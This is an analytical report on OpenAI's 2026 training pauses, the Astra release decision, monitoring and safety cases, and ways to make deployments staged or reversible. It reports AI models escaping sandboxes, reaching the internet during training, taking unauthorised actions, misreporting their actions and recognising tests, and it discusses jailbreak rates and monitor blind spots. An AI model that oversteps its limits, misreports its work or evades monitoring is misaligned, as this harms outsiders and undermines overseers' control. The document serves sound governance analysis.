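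A separate concern involved Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the upper of its two capability thresholds, in cybersecurity. It had concluded this only the night before, from early test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

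On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two more pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many smaller jobs were also on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development in response to safety concerns.

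| What OpenAI stopped | When | Stated condition for restarting | OpenAI's explanation when it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | After the July break-in | A check of each job | Some jobs resumed under new controls; others needed more changes |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Time to secure and test the research systems | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
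| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More evidence of aligned behaviour | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| The release of Astra | 7 August to 3 September | The right safeguards | Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in safety tests |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards | Engineers had investigated the cause and added blocks in two layers |

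OpenAI gave somewhat inconsistent explanations for the August pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later it wrote that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused training to harden its training systems. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, while the company's own posts in August said only that it might be.

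The reason for a pause determines what evidence should end it. OpenAI's isolation was weak, so it had to show that its models could no longer get out. Because Astra's hacking ability was also a problem, OpenAI had to show that outsiders could neither steal the model nor misuse it.

### How OpenAI justified restarting the large run

On 18 August OpenAI said that before starting its largest training run, it wanted to carry out smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment means making a model act as its developers intend and accept human oversight.

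Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run it had been holding back. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, explained that the company had done so after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. This was a different condition from the one it had announced. Meeting these requirements shows that engineers had finished a piece of work, but OpenAI did not tell readers what the smaller runs had found or how much evidence of alignment it considered enough. In 2017, NIH similarly gave the existence of a new framework as its only reason for ending the first gain-of-function pause.

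The July incident supports the framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A lower standard for training than for release has a reasonable defence, since a company can stop a training run at any time and no customer has the model yet. But the incident had just shown that a model can harm outsiders before release. OpenAI also reported that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its customers' use of its models had therefore been better protected than its own research.

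OpenAI had closed some of this gap by 18 August. It now required monitoring of all training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above used tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation of the original failure, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published independent reports on it. However, OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, only two days before the large run restarted, which left little time for anyone to question whether the repairs were sufficient.

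### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by arguing that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A company pauses to put safeguards in place, so one that already has them gains little by stopping. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work.

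Some public evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported nine days earlier that Anthropic and Meta had each found their models escaping from isolated environments in internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

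These counts rank the two models fairly only if the institute tested both equally often, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its own research may not have been active in those tests. The counts do show that Anthropic's models were capable of the same kind of misbehaviour, so Anthropic's case depended on its safeguards, not on better-behaved models. To support that case, Anthropic would have had to show how often its models overstep their limits during training with the safeguards on. Later in the year, Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks, so even if its argument was right in August, it did not hold for the next model.

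Others doubted that a short pause would be enough. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers at the laboratories were worried because the problem had turned out to be "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". If so, two weeks of engineering could make it harder for a model to escape its environment, but would do less to reduce its tendency to try.

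### The Critical rating and the limits on access

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously undiscovered flaws. In trials led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

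This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, because the model performed the dangerous task instead of answering questions about it. OpenAI therefore had to rely on safeguards, as Anthropic had with Fable 5.

In the same post, OpenAI said that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The public therefore learned on a single day that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical and that it was about to go on sale. OpenAI published the system card with the detailed test results when it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Outsiders could not examine the full evidence before then.

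The safeguards had to address both misuse of Astra and harmful actions that Astra might take unasked. To limit misuse, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders, were to get access later. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work introduced on 5 November.

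OpenAI relied mainly on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. Astra had to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most OpenAI staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI drew on that experience when it designed the safeguards for customers.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A user of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex could review a paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI promised to reduce these interruptions over time, but it did not estimate how common they would be or say what evidence would justify loosening the safeguards.

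The limit on advanced cyber work protects the public only if ordinary users can't get around it. OpenAI could have checked this by giving a jailbroken copy of the public version the hard tasks that Astra had done with Daybreak Blue access. The same kind of test would have settled the dispute over Fable 5.

### The release evidence and its baselines

Most of the evidence that OpenAI highlighted compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

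| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI's fixed set of attacks was designed to beat earlier models |
| Trying to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% of tests | None | Neither model had its usual cyber safeguards |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many | A flag records only what the monitors noticed |

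OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, and that those models are therefore expected to refuse less often. If the 59% comes from this set, as seems likely, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra's high score does not merely reflect training against the same attacker.

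Astra gave unsafe help in 8.5% of these attacks, and this figure is more useful than the difference between the two models. If attempts were independent, eight attempts would give an attacker a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Against Sol, two attempts would give a 65% chance. An attacker would need about six times as many attempts against Astra as against Sol for the same chance of success. That is a real gain, but it would not by itself stop a persistent attacker.

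OpenAI did not intend to rely on refusals alone. According to the system card, these tests left out the classifiers and other protections around the public model, which make a successful jailbreak much harder. The jailbreak success rate against the complete system therefore matters most for the release, but OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September did not include it. The system card reports that Astra again did better than earlier models in a more realistic test, in which attackers adapt over a conversation and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

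OpenAI based the second test in the table on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong in July and added, as bait, nearby systems that a model could try to break into instead of solving the task. Sol tried to break into them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks properly, so it did not avoid break-ins simply by giving up on every task.

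Sol's result makes Astra's more convincing because it shows that the test can detect the problem. Sol thus served as the kind of reference model that Kaur recommended. But OpenAI did not report the number of tests in its announcement, and a score of zero means little without that number.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and evidence that the model can recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may avoid misbehaving for that reason. The caution is correct, but it would have been more useful before the release.

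The third comparison came from a simulation of work that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, but gave neither number. The difference would be convincing if Sol had received 540 flags, one for every 100 tasks, and Astra 270, but it could easily be chance if the counts were six and three.

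OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, which makes the number of flags harder to interpret because it depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors notice as well as how much there is. If the monitors had caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that serious misbehaviour had fallen by only a quarter (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75). These detection rates are invented. OpenAI would need to measure the real ones before using the flags as evidence that Astra misbehaves half as often.

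### Whether doing better than a predecessor is enough

These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol and harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Even if that is true, the most aligned model available may still be too dangerous to release. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case must show that a system is "acceptably safe". A comparison with Sol can help show that Astra meets this standard only if Sol's risk was acceptable and Astra's total risk is no greater.

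The second condition is doubtful because Astra can do more harm when its safeguards fail. A rough formula for the risk of misuse is:

relative risk = (share of attacks that succeed on Astra ÷ share that succeed on Sol) × (harm per success with Astra ÷ harm per success with Sol)

Based on the refusal tests, the first ratio is 8.5 / 41, or about 0.21. Astra's overall risk is therefore lower than Sol's only if a successful jailbreak of Astra does less than about 4.8 times as much harm as one of Sol. Nobody knows whether this second ratio, of harm per jailbreak, is 2 or 50, but OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical because Astra can carry out attacks that Sol can't. The formula also assumes that people attack both models equally often, though criminals have more reason to persist with the more capable one. However, the classifiers and the limits on access may have improved by more than the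 refusal rate did.

Comparing a model with its predecessor works better for the model's own unauthorised actions than for misuse. If customers give Astra tasks they would have given to Sol, and Astra misbehaves half as often, the release reduces the number of incidents. This benefit disappears if people use Astra for more than twice as many tasks, or if its mistakes are more than twice as harmful. The release has no similar benefit for misuse while the old model remains available, because it gives attackers another option and they can choose whichever model is more useful.

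Being safer than Sol was also a low bar for a model with Astra's abilities. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was about the same size as Sol, and Sol itself took the bait in more than half of OpenAI's tests. Sol was still a good control for checking that the test worked.

OpenAI's framework set an absolute standard, but a vague one, so the decision relied on comparisons with Sol more than they justified. The decision would have been easier to check if OpenAI had set, before the tests, a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks on the complete system.

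### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, based on the same kind of comparison. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of accurately reporting its actions. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Kanchwala described it as a cancellation.

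Comparing a model with its predecessor is a better reason to stop a release than to approve one. A model that is at least as capable as the last one and less trustworthy is clearly a step backwards, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting on that. But if each model only has to match the one before, the safety of every later model depends on the first having been safe enough, and OpenAI had cleared the original Astra largely by comparing it with Sol.

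The researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, and most wanted firmer measures to back it up. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and saw no reason to apply a different standard to AI. The comparison is good partly because a car's brakes have to meet a fixed requirement, not just outperform last year's. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

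Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said OpenAI could train later versions of the model to do better on the two tests it had failed but leave the underlying problem unfixed. "We need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests," he said. A fair check would therefore include new tests, written after the retraining by people who had no part in it. Barez also wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

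Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical. He called the decision a small step and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. His remark seems too harsh for September, when OpenAI had withheld a product and stopped training. But no outside body had required either step, and OpenAI could reverse both at any time.

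### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

The September pause in training began when an agent in a training exercise gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

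OpenAI had resumed its large run on 28 August because its new requirements were in place, including one that no single breach should be enough to let a model reach the internet. In this incident, 23 days later, a model reached it. OpenAI had written in August that it had "started implementing" the stronger requirements, so they may not yet have covered the environment where this happened. They may also have covered it and failed. Either way, having requirements in place was weaker evidence for restarting than it had sounded.

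The response also took about five times as long as OpenAI's own standard allowed, if this alert was among the most urgent. OpenAI had announced in August that, for such alerts, its teams should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. But detection had improved since July, when OpenAI began treating the break-in as a security incident only the day after an internal service had failed.

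According to Beaumont, OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the company's own confidence, much like the "sufficient" safeguards in its framework. Before restarting, OpenAI took the more concrete steps of investigating the cause and adding blocks in two independent layers.

An outside team could check a repair like this by trying the same route again. Two independent layers also protect much better than one. If each fails once in 100 attempts, both will fail together only once in 10,000. This holds only if they don't share a weakness, such as a configuration error that disables both. The estimate also doesn't cover routes that nobody has found yet. For those, OpenAI relies on continually having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

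OpenAI later said that stopping work on its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. That disadvantage makes the pause more credible as a safety measure, but it also gave the company a reason to end the pause quickly.

### The safety case guidelines of 28 September

On the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety documents on frontier training runs. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' wishes. OpenAI called them early guidelines and said it was working on a framework to formalize them.

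The third part is the most useful addition, because a developer that has to account for earlier incidents in its argument for continuing can't rely only on tests that went well. The safety document for the next run would have to cover the September breach and why the August requirements had not prevented it.

The restart on 1 October was an obvious first occasion to use the guidelines. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI's account of the restart describes the investigation and repairs but no safety document. The company may have written one internally. Publishing even a short version would have helped show whether OpenAI could meet its own proposal and what evidence it considers sufficient.

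### The November rules on moving a model to wider use

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more general procedure. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

| Stage | Setting | Main evidence or protection |
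|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Tests of the isolation, and monitoring of all use |
| Use by staff | Access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, passed before it leaves isolation |
| Public release | Many more users, some of them hostile | Further safety tests, a published system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

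The rules correct an important weakness in earlier practice by treating staff use as a separate decision from public release. OpenAI describes the move out of isolation as a major change in risk, because a model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. A review only before public release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm. Staff use also provides evidence for the later decision, since OpenAI re-examines warnings from this stage before it releases a model to the public.

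OpenAI also writes that, given the current state of research, alignment alone can't prevent harm, so a model in training has to stay isolated. OpenAI does not treat good behaviour as sufficient even inside its own laboratory. This implies that test results like Astra's may help support wider use alongside other safeguards, but can't justify it on their own.

Some of the new requirements are measurable. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and an outsider could verify this by timing it. That figure excludes the time people take to decide, which probably accounted for much of the delay in September. More importantly, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

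The review itself is harder to assess because OpenAI has not said what result a model needs to pass. All the reviewers named in the rules belong to the company or its parent foundation. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. Outside testers take part only before the public release of the most capable models, although both the July break-in and the September breach happened during research.

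Any OpenAI employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. OpenAI also investigates failed safeguards even when they did no harm. These rules should produce a better record of failures than the US government has for laboratory accidents. OpenAI has no similar rule for publishing the reviews that let a model proceed, so outsiders are more likely to learn that a safeguard failed than why OpenAI had considered it good enough.

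## Ways to make a release decision staged or reversible

OpenAI's November rules divide a model's path from the laboratory to the public into stages, and researchers have published several other ways to do this. Staging limits the harm if a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, and it gives the developer time to gather evidence before widening access further. That evidence is much less useful if the developer can't withdraw access when problems appear.

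### Lending a model instead of handing it over

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* lists the main options from least to most open: a fully closed system, staged release, a hosted website, an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), downloadable weights, and publication of everything, including the training data. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. An API is the most open of these options that still lets the developer cut users off.

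*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that keeps the file can still let people use the tool, allowing some uses and not others. Sharing only part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either couldn't use it at all or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

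Structured access needs controls on copying and modification as well as on use. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, partly because people could modify the versions they had downloaded.

The methods that might make a release of downloadable weights reversible are less developed than structured access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technological obstacle to structured access, but gave its lowest readiness rating to models that run only on particular hardware and models that users can't retrain for dangerous purposes. Approving each person who downloads the weights is no substitute, since any of them can pass the file on.

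### Dividing access by user, function and volume

A developer that hosts its model can open it to some users before others, as Anthropic and Google did in 2026. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter access conditions for more capable models. Small models for teaching would be as open as possible, while access to more capable ones could require registration, identity checks and monitoring, so that an identifiable person is accountable for each use.

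The developer can also divide access by function. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, it allowed uses such as extracting keywords, prohibited uses such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. This works best when the dangerous function is easy to separate from the useful ones, which is why Anthropic could unblock medical questions in Fable 5 more easily than penetration testing.

Volume limits cap the number of users, the requests each can make per hour, or the applications that other companies can build on the model. They reduce the damage someone misusing the model can do before anyone notices. However, *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a system available from giving people the resources and ease of use they need to benefit from it. A developer can expand access considerably without formally moving to a new stage, since a lower price or a simpler interface could bring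 in many more users, including harmful ones.

A small trial also provides little evidence about rare misuse. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a model to cause serious harm, and that the trial's participants are a random sample of the public:

| People in the trial | Expected number of serious misusers | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
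| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If one user in 100,000 would seriously misuse a model, a trial with 10,000 people would probably include no such user, but a release to 10 million would include about 100. In practice, a trial is even less likely to reveal misuse, because developers choose trustworthy people for early access and monitoring misses some misuse. Such trials are better at finding false positives and ordinary faults.

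Much of the technology for these controls already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify and enforce limits on models in use, and found that 15 relied on technology that major providers already run commercially. But these 15 are ready only if the company hosting the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that hosts a model itself. One researcher made the ratings, and a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

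### What a developer can take back

The most detailed plan for reversing a release is by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, who borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. They sorted the available measures into five kinds:

1. blocking some users, or allowing only approved ones
2. limiting how often people can use the model
3. removing capabilities or features, for example by filtering answers
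4. prohibiting certain uses
5. shutting the model down

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and users then build agents that run a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further restrictions and tracking.

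Keeping the service open for approved customers is not always safe. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to defeat a company's filters. The company shuts out even its approved customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can disable their account at once. If the person has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but tightening access to the model may stop others from doing the same. Removing the underlying capability may require retraining and then more tests, since a repair can create new faults. They acknowledge that none of this applies to models with open weights.

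### What restores the restriction

These measures help only if something prompts the developer to use them in time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) therefore recommends combining them with thresholds for action and continuous logging and monitoring. An incident can set them off, and so can a broken condition or an expiry date:

| Means of reversal | What someone must monitor | Who acts | How fast | What it can't undo |
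|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident trigger | Incidents and warning signs | Software, or staff on duty | Seconds if automatic, often hours if not | The incident itself |
| Condition | Whether the developer or user keeps to the terms | Whoever set the terms | Only after someone discovers the breach | Harm done during the breach |
| Expiry date | New evidence, before renewal | Nobody has to; access ends by default | On the date and no earlier | Harm done before the date |
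| Deployment correction | Use of the model, and customers' dependence on it | The developer or the company hosting the model | Minutes to ban an account, much longer to retrain | Copied weights, and knowledge that users have gained |

In O'Brien and colleagues' example of an incident trigger for biological weapons, the company calls an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent by similar means. It then moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has fixed the problem. Including harmless agents in the trigger lets the company act before there is a real weapon.

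Triggers depend heavily on what the monitoring can detect. In a third scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power, which makes 15% of its answers irrelevant. People see only a tenth of those irrelevant answers, so they can mark at most 1.5% of all answers as unsatisfactory for this reason. The company's limit for automatic shutdown is 3%. If that limit is a share of all answers, the shutdown starts only when 30% are irrelevant, an hour or more after the problem began. A lower limit would trigger the shutdown sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who receive too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously.

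Who has the authority to act matters as much as the threshold for acting. In the same scenario, the head of the security team shuts the model down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the response plan allows it. The paper also cites Toyota's rule that any worker on the production line can stop it. In OpenAI's September breach, the decision to stop came slowly even though detection was quick.

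The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends keeping rollback and shutdown possible wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, but few governments are ready to intervene. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal power to stop a deployment, which helps explain why officials used export controls against Fable 5.

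A condition can be easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but someone has to report the breach. The EcoHealth Alliance did not promptly report that a hybrid virus had exceeded NIH's limit, and HHS did not suspend its grant until 2024. The Commerce Department's power to restore its controls on Anthropic has another weakness, which is that its terms are vague.

If approvals expired, nobody would need to prove a breach to end them. Shevlane describes a technical version in which software on a user's own computer needs a licence key that stops working after a set time, but considers this less secure than hosting. Srivastava proposes that the test evidence used to argue for a release should also have an expiry date.

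An approval with an expiry date would lapse unless someone made the case for renewing it, whereas access to Astra or Fable 5 continues unless someone makes a case against it. But a useful model could go offline because a reviewer was late, much as the first gain-of-function pause continued because the new policy was late. Reviewers might also renew approvals automatically to avoid this, which would leave the expiry date providing little protection.

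### Bringing a withdrawn model back

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and permanent withdrawal if no fix is good enough. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's rule that resuming should take more evidence than stopping. But O'Brien and colleagues leave the specific requirements to future research.

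In a working example from medicine, several companies paused COVID-19 vaccine and drug trials when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. During such a pause, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators can accept its advice or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue one trial. The process was slow, but the company did not decide alone that its product was safe enough to resume testing.

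### Who should judge the evidence

Structured access leaves much power with the developer, which decides who may use the model and for what. Shevlane accepts this criticism but doubts that publishing the weights would solve the problem, because openness lets everyone use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Governments could set the rules for access instead, or a shared platform could host many developers' models under common standards. This is a good answer to the claim that only openness is democratic, though it depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

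Outside judges also need enough access to reach a conclusion of their own. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
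|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, including of versions without safeguards, and read the model's reasoning | Basic facts about training and internal tests; more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also retrain it on the evaluators' own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
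| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal reports and details of training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Evaluators who can only ask the model questions may mistake a refusal for inability, or overlook a hidden behaviour that retraining would bring out. Extra time lets them design new tests and repeat failed ones. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

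The third level of access suits the decisions in this report best, because developers may rely on outside tests when they lift a restriction. But Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had tried this level on a closed model. They think developers could provide the second level now, which would already be an improvement on a few days of asking the model questions.

Evaluators with more access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a malicious one could misuse an unprotected version of the model. Accounts that expire automatically, testing on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements reduce these risks. A longer evaluation can also delay a release, or produce results for a version that the developer has since changed. The paper relies on public information about current practice, so it may understate the access some evaluators already have.

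Even with perfect access, evaluators could settle only the technical questions. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that oversight of gain-of-function research was "always a political issue of public concern" and that specialists lost public trust by treating it as their own business. Similarly, an AI evaluator can estimate how often a safeguard fails but has no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept.

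### Why developers hesitate to withdraw a model

The longer a model has been available, the harder it is to withdraw. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on them. Fable 5 had been available for no more than three days when the export controls took it offline, but security experts soon asked for it back. Suddenly shutting down a model could endanger lives if hospitals or emergency services relied on it.

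O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such customers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow the developer to withdraw a model and should exempt safety shutdowns from uptime guarantees, because penalties for downtime would pressure the developer to restart the model too early. These terms protect the developer better than the customer, who may have failed to maintain the fallback.

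Withdrawing a model also loses the developer money and damages its reputation, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. The paper suggests that companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use. A fund would need strict rules, because a company that expects compensation for withdrawing a model has less reason to test it properly before release.

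Being able to withdraw a model can make developers careless about releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may lead developers to play down risks before release and rely too much on correcting them afterwards. The option to withdraw a model is a good reason to accept some uncertainty about harms that are small and quick to detect, but not about biological weapons, where a single successful misuse could do irreversible harm.

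### Gain-of-function research as a precedent for AI

Several writers have compared AI with gain-of-function research. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) likens calls to pause generative AI to the moratorium on genetic engineering that scientists proposed at the 1975 Asilomar conference. It also discusses the halt to H5N1 experiments. That halt is a discouraging precedent because the researchers ended it on their own judgement.

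*Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a 2024 course project by Roberts, compares gain-of-function experiments with red teaming, since both deliberately look for dangers to prepare for them. Roberts was struck that governments tightly regulate gain-of-function experiments but only encourage red teaming. One reason for the difference is that most red teams look for abilities a model already has, while a gain-of-function experiment creates a new danger. The comparison is closer when testers retrain a model to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

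The virologist Angela Rasmussen objects to the comparison from the other side. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she contrasts AI developers with virologists, who must obey institutional, local and federal rules and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". She is right about who has to obey safety laws, but the gaps in the P3CO framework show that US oversight has been weaker than she suggests.

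Other virologists worry that AI companies are becoming regulators of biology. In September 2026, Amodei described cases in which researchers had used Claude to modify viruses, and called one case gain-of-function work. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed many of the examples as basic research and objected that a company could decide such work was dangerous and "just shut it down". Honigsbaum also points out that turning a virus design into a weapon still requires an advanced laboratory and people willing to do the experiments.

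*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a procedure for AI-enabled biology much like the one for pathogens. Reviewers would consider the model's capabilities, its intended use and safer alternatives before the research begins, and would continue to review the research until it ends. This is practical for a research project with a stated purpose, but it would not work for general release of a model, because nobody can review the purpose of every request from millions of users.

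The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) argues that AI experts, like gain-of-function researchers, are developing a technology without knowing where it will lead. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* considers whether campaigning to ban gain-of-function research on viruses would teach people how to ban dangerous AI. Its author vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress in their field.

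A ban on AI development would need a condition for ending it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work until there is "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think could take decades. This is far more demanding than the US government's condition for ending either gain-of-function pause, because it requires knowledge about the danger rather than a finished policy. Someone would still have to decide when the confidence was justified.
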